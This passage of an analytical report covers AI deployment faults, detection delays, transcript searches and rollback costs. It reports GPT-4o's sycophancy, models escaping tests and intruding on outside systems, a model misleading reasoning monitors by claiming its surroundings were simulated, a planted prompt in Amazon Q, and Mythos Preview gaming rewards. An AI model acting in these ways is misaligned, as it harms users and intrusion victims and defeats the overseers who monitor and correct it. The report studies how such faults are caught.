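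One change in the update was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI also used as a measure in its A/B tests. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if the approval comes from flattery. The A/B test was therefore unlikely to reveal that the model pleased users too much, even with a larger sample, though it could have shown that users disliked the model.

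Commenting on OpenAI's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. In hindsight this is right, but OpenAI did not say how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they usually have such doubts, blocking every release that raises them would delay many harmless updates. A less disruptive response would be to design a specific test for each vague doubt, for example by asking the model to judge a series of bad ideas that users are proud of.

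The rollout was also fast, reaching all users by Friday, April 25. OpenAI then watched usage and feedback for two days, so most of the waiting period came after everyone had the update. Based on what it saw, the company changed the system prompt late Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to keep the service stable.

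OpenAI has since promised to treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also plans to let users who want to give direct feedback test some updates early. These volunteers may be less likely than ordinary users to ask a chatbot for the deeply personal advice that made sycophancy dangerous.

### Why Anthropic's checks missed its faults

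Anthropic's evaluations missed the server faults of summer 2025, and the first complaints, in early August, looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic began to investigate only in late August, about three weeks after the routing error began, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

The faults in Claude Code in spring 2026 got past a different set of checks, including use of the product by Anthropic's own staff. Many of the staff were using a version made for testing new features. Their sessions also included an internal-only experiment with message queues, which made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic now intends to have more of its staff use the exact version that the public gets.

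The choice of evaluations also mattered. According to an engineering article by Anthropic, Claude Code's developers at first relied on feedback from staff and users, then added evaluations for narrow qualities such as concision, and later for more complex behavior. An instruction limiting messages to 25 words would presumably do well on a concision test. To find the harm it did, engineers had to test something the instruction was not meant to change.

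Anthropic has promised gradual rollouts and soak periods (running a change for a while before releasing it more widely) for any change that "could trade off against intelligence". The lower default effort clearly fits that description. The reasoning bug came from a change that engineers regarded as an efficiency improvement, so they might not have applied the rule to it. Rolling out every change gradually by default would remove the need for this judgment, but it would delay many harmless changes.

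Without a gradual rollout, customers did much of the testing. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had canceled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Users also complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's responses. Slow detection can therefore cause harm that error logs don't record, because people who have been told for weeks that they are imagining a problem may not believe the eventual explanation.

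### Detecting timeouts and bad answers

Companies find some faults in their AI services quickly. Ranganathan and colleagues studied 156 severe incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. Automated systems caught about 74% of them before any customer complained. Roughly 38 of the incidents were timeouts, in which a request takes longer than a set limit.

A timeout is easy to detect because a program only has to compare the elapsed time with a limit. A healthy service has few timeouts, so an increase stands out. Bad answers are harder to detect because a program or person has to determine what a good answer would have been. Even a healthy model gives some bad answers, so the monitoring system also has to check whether there are more than usual.

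Only about five of Microsoft's incidents involved invalid output caused by a misconfiguration. In a separate case, a speech model sometimes produced malformed sequences, and the next program in the chain returned errors because it could not read them. Output that was readable but wrong would not have caused those errors. The 74% figure also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, since the study started from recorded incidents. Faults are especially easy to miss in services with little traffic, where a few failures may not trigger an alert.

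Other steps often took longer than detection. A quarter of the incidents took more than about 32 hours to bring under control in April, and more than about 49 hours in May. About 28% needed an urgent change to code or configuration, which took the longest because engineers had to check it first. Moving traffic to healthy servers or restarting faulty ones was quicker, but solved only about 13% of incidents.

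Public outage notices show how fast a company can respond when a fault produces errors. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) describes a September outage that the company announced after seven minutes and ended within 80 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes a June fault that caused errors in around 10% of requests. The company announced it after six minutes, and it lasted about two hours. On February 3, 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI put an unexpected type of data into a critical part of ChatGPT's software, and the service recovered fully in just under three hours. Anthropic's routing error affected a larger share of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak than the roughly 10% of all requests affected in June, but it lasted six weeks.

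### How long the faults lasted

The table lists faults that changed or could have changed how a system behaved, from the shortest to the longest.

| Fault | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Retired instructions in Grok, July 2025 | About 16 hours | xAI, the next morning, when the posts were already public |
| "White genocide" edit to Grok, May 2025 | Less than a day | Users and journalists |
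| Length limit in Claude Code, April 2026 | 4 days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints about earlier faults |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 5 days | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback |
| Planted prompt in Amazon Q, July 2025 | 7 days | Security researchers |
| Stray characters from Claude, August 2025 | 8 days | Probably users |
| Top-k bug in Claude, August 2025 | About 10 to 17 days, depending on the model | Users |
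| Lost reasoning in Claude Code, March 2026 | 15 days | Users |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, March 2026 | 34 days | Users |
| Misrouted Claude requests, August 2025 | 6 weeks on Anthropic's own services | Users |
| Generative feature in Tessa, 2022 or 2023 | Possibly 5 months or more | Users |
| Open network in Irregular's tests, 2026 | About 6 months from the first known incident | Anthropic, in a search of old records |

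Outsiders probably noticed the problem first in eight of the twelve cases. For the routing error and the top-k bug, Anthropic publicly credited detailed user reports with helping to identify the cause.

Grok's obvious public faults ended within a day, while the faults that made Claude worse at its work lasted for days or weeks. The length limit lasted only four days because engineers were already investigating earlier complaints. It might have lasted much longer if it had been the only fault.

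The true range of durations is probably wider, because the longest-lasting faults may never have been found.

### Searching old transcripts

No one complained about the open network in Irregular's security tests. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own tests for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and within a day had found three incidents involving six runs. Neither of the two victims Anthropic was initially able to reach had noticed the intrusion.

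This search missed the January incident with an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to look through the records to save time, and the agent overlooked a group of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff found the group, which included the incident, in August while collecting material for METR, the outside evaluator. A search of this kind should use network records to identify which runs had internet access, so that relevant transcripts aren't left out.

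Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

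The search found all four incidents again, which is encouraging but limited evidence that it was thorough. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The engineers also knew what those four looked like when they designed the search. A stronger check would be to plant a few dozen realistic fake incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

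A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also be misled by it. When Anthropic tested a new set of monitors on the old transcripts, those that relied on reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated. Network records are more reliable here because they show whether a run connected to an outside address, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

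A company can search afterward to learn whom to notify, but by then it is too late to prevent the harm. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. It has since added a program that looks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

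### The costs of caution

Gradual release slows down useful changes along with harmful ones. If an operator runs one canary at a time and each takes two days, it can make about 180 releases a year. It may respond by putting many changes into each release, but then it can't tell from a failed canary which change was at fault. Google recommends small releases for this reason. An operator could also use short canaries for minor settings and longer ones for prompts, models and permissions.

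Gradual release can also delay a repair. In September 2025, Anthropic's corrected routing logic took 12 days to reach all of the company's own services. A slow release makes sense when a repair might cause new problems, but some users still have the original fault until the release is complete.

Monitoring the quality of answers conflicts with privacy. To check 373 answers, a person or program has to read 373 conversations, some of which may concern a user's health or an employer's secrets. Anthropic's privacy rules slowed its diagnosis in 2025, but users might not confide in a chatbot if its maker's staff could read any conversation they liked. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts partly because so many came from its own tests and training rather than from customers.

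Some methods reduce the conflict. An operator can send its own test questions through the live service, as Anthropic now does continuously, or have a program score conversations and show engineers only the totals. Users can also choose to submit a conversation. But test questions may not resemble real ones, a program may not recognize a new kind of fault, and users who submit conversations are not a random sample.

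A rollback can undo changes that users need. OpenAI's GPT-4o update was meant partly to improve the model's use of memory and more recent information, and rolling it back to remove the sycophancy withdrew those changes too. The loss would be more serious if a release contained both a bad prompt and a security fix, because rolling back would reopen the security hole. Engineers can avoid this by releasing the two separately or by giving the prompt a separate switch.

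A rollback also requires the old version to be ready to run. One arrangement keeps complete copies of the old and new versions running side by side, so operators only have to redirect traffic to roll back. Google notes that this takes twice the resources, which for a large AI model could mean leaving many expensive chips idle. When the old version is available, a rollback can be fast. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change that engineers reversed within an hour.

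Developers can also roll back training, though this loses more work than rolling back a deployment. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after the model began to game its rewards. It had been writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic restarted from weights saved before the model had learned this behavior, and changed the training tasks to prevent the model from relearning it.

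Rolling back a deployment does not undo what the system has already done. When Amazon withdrew the compromised version of its coding assistant, the copies on customers' computers remained until customers updated them. Restoring an agent's old permissions does not bring back a database it deleted, and correcting a chatbot's prompt does not help people who have already followed its advice.
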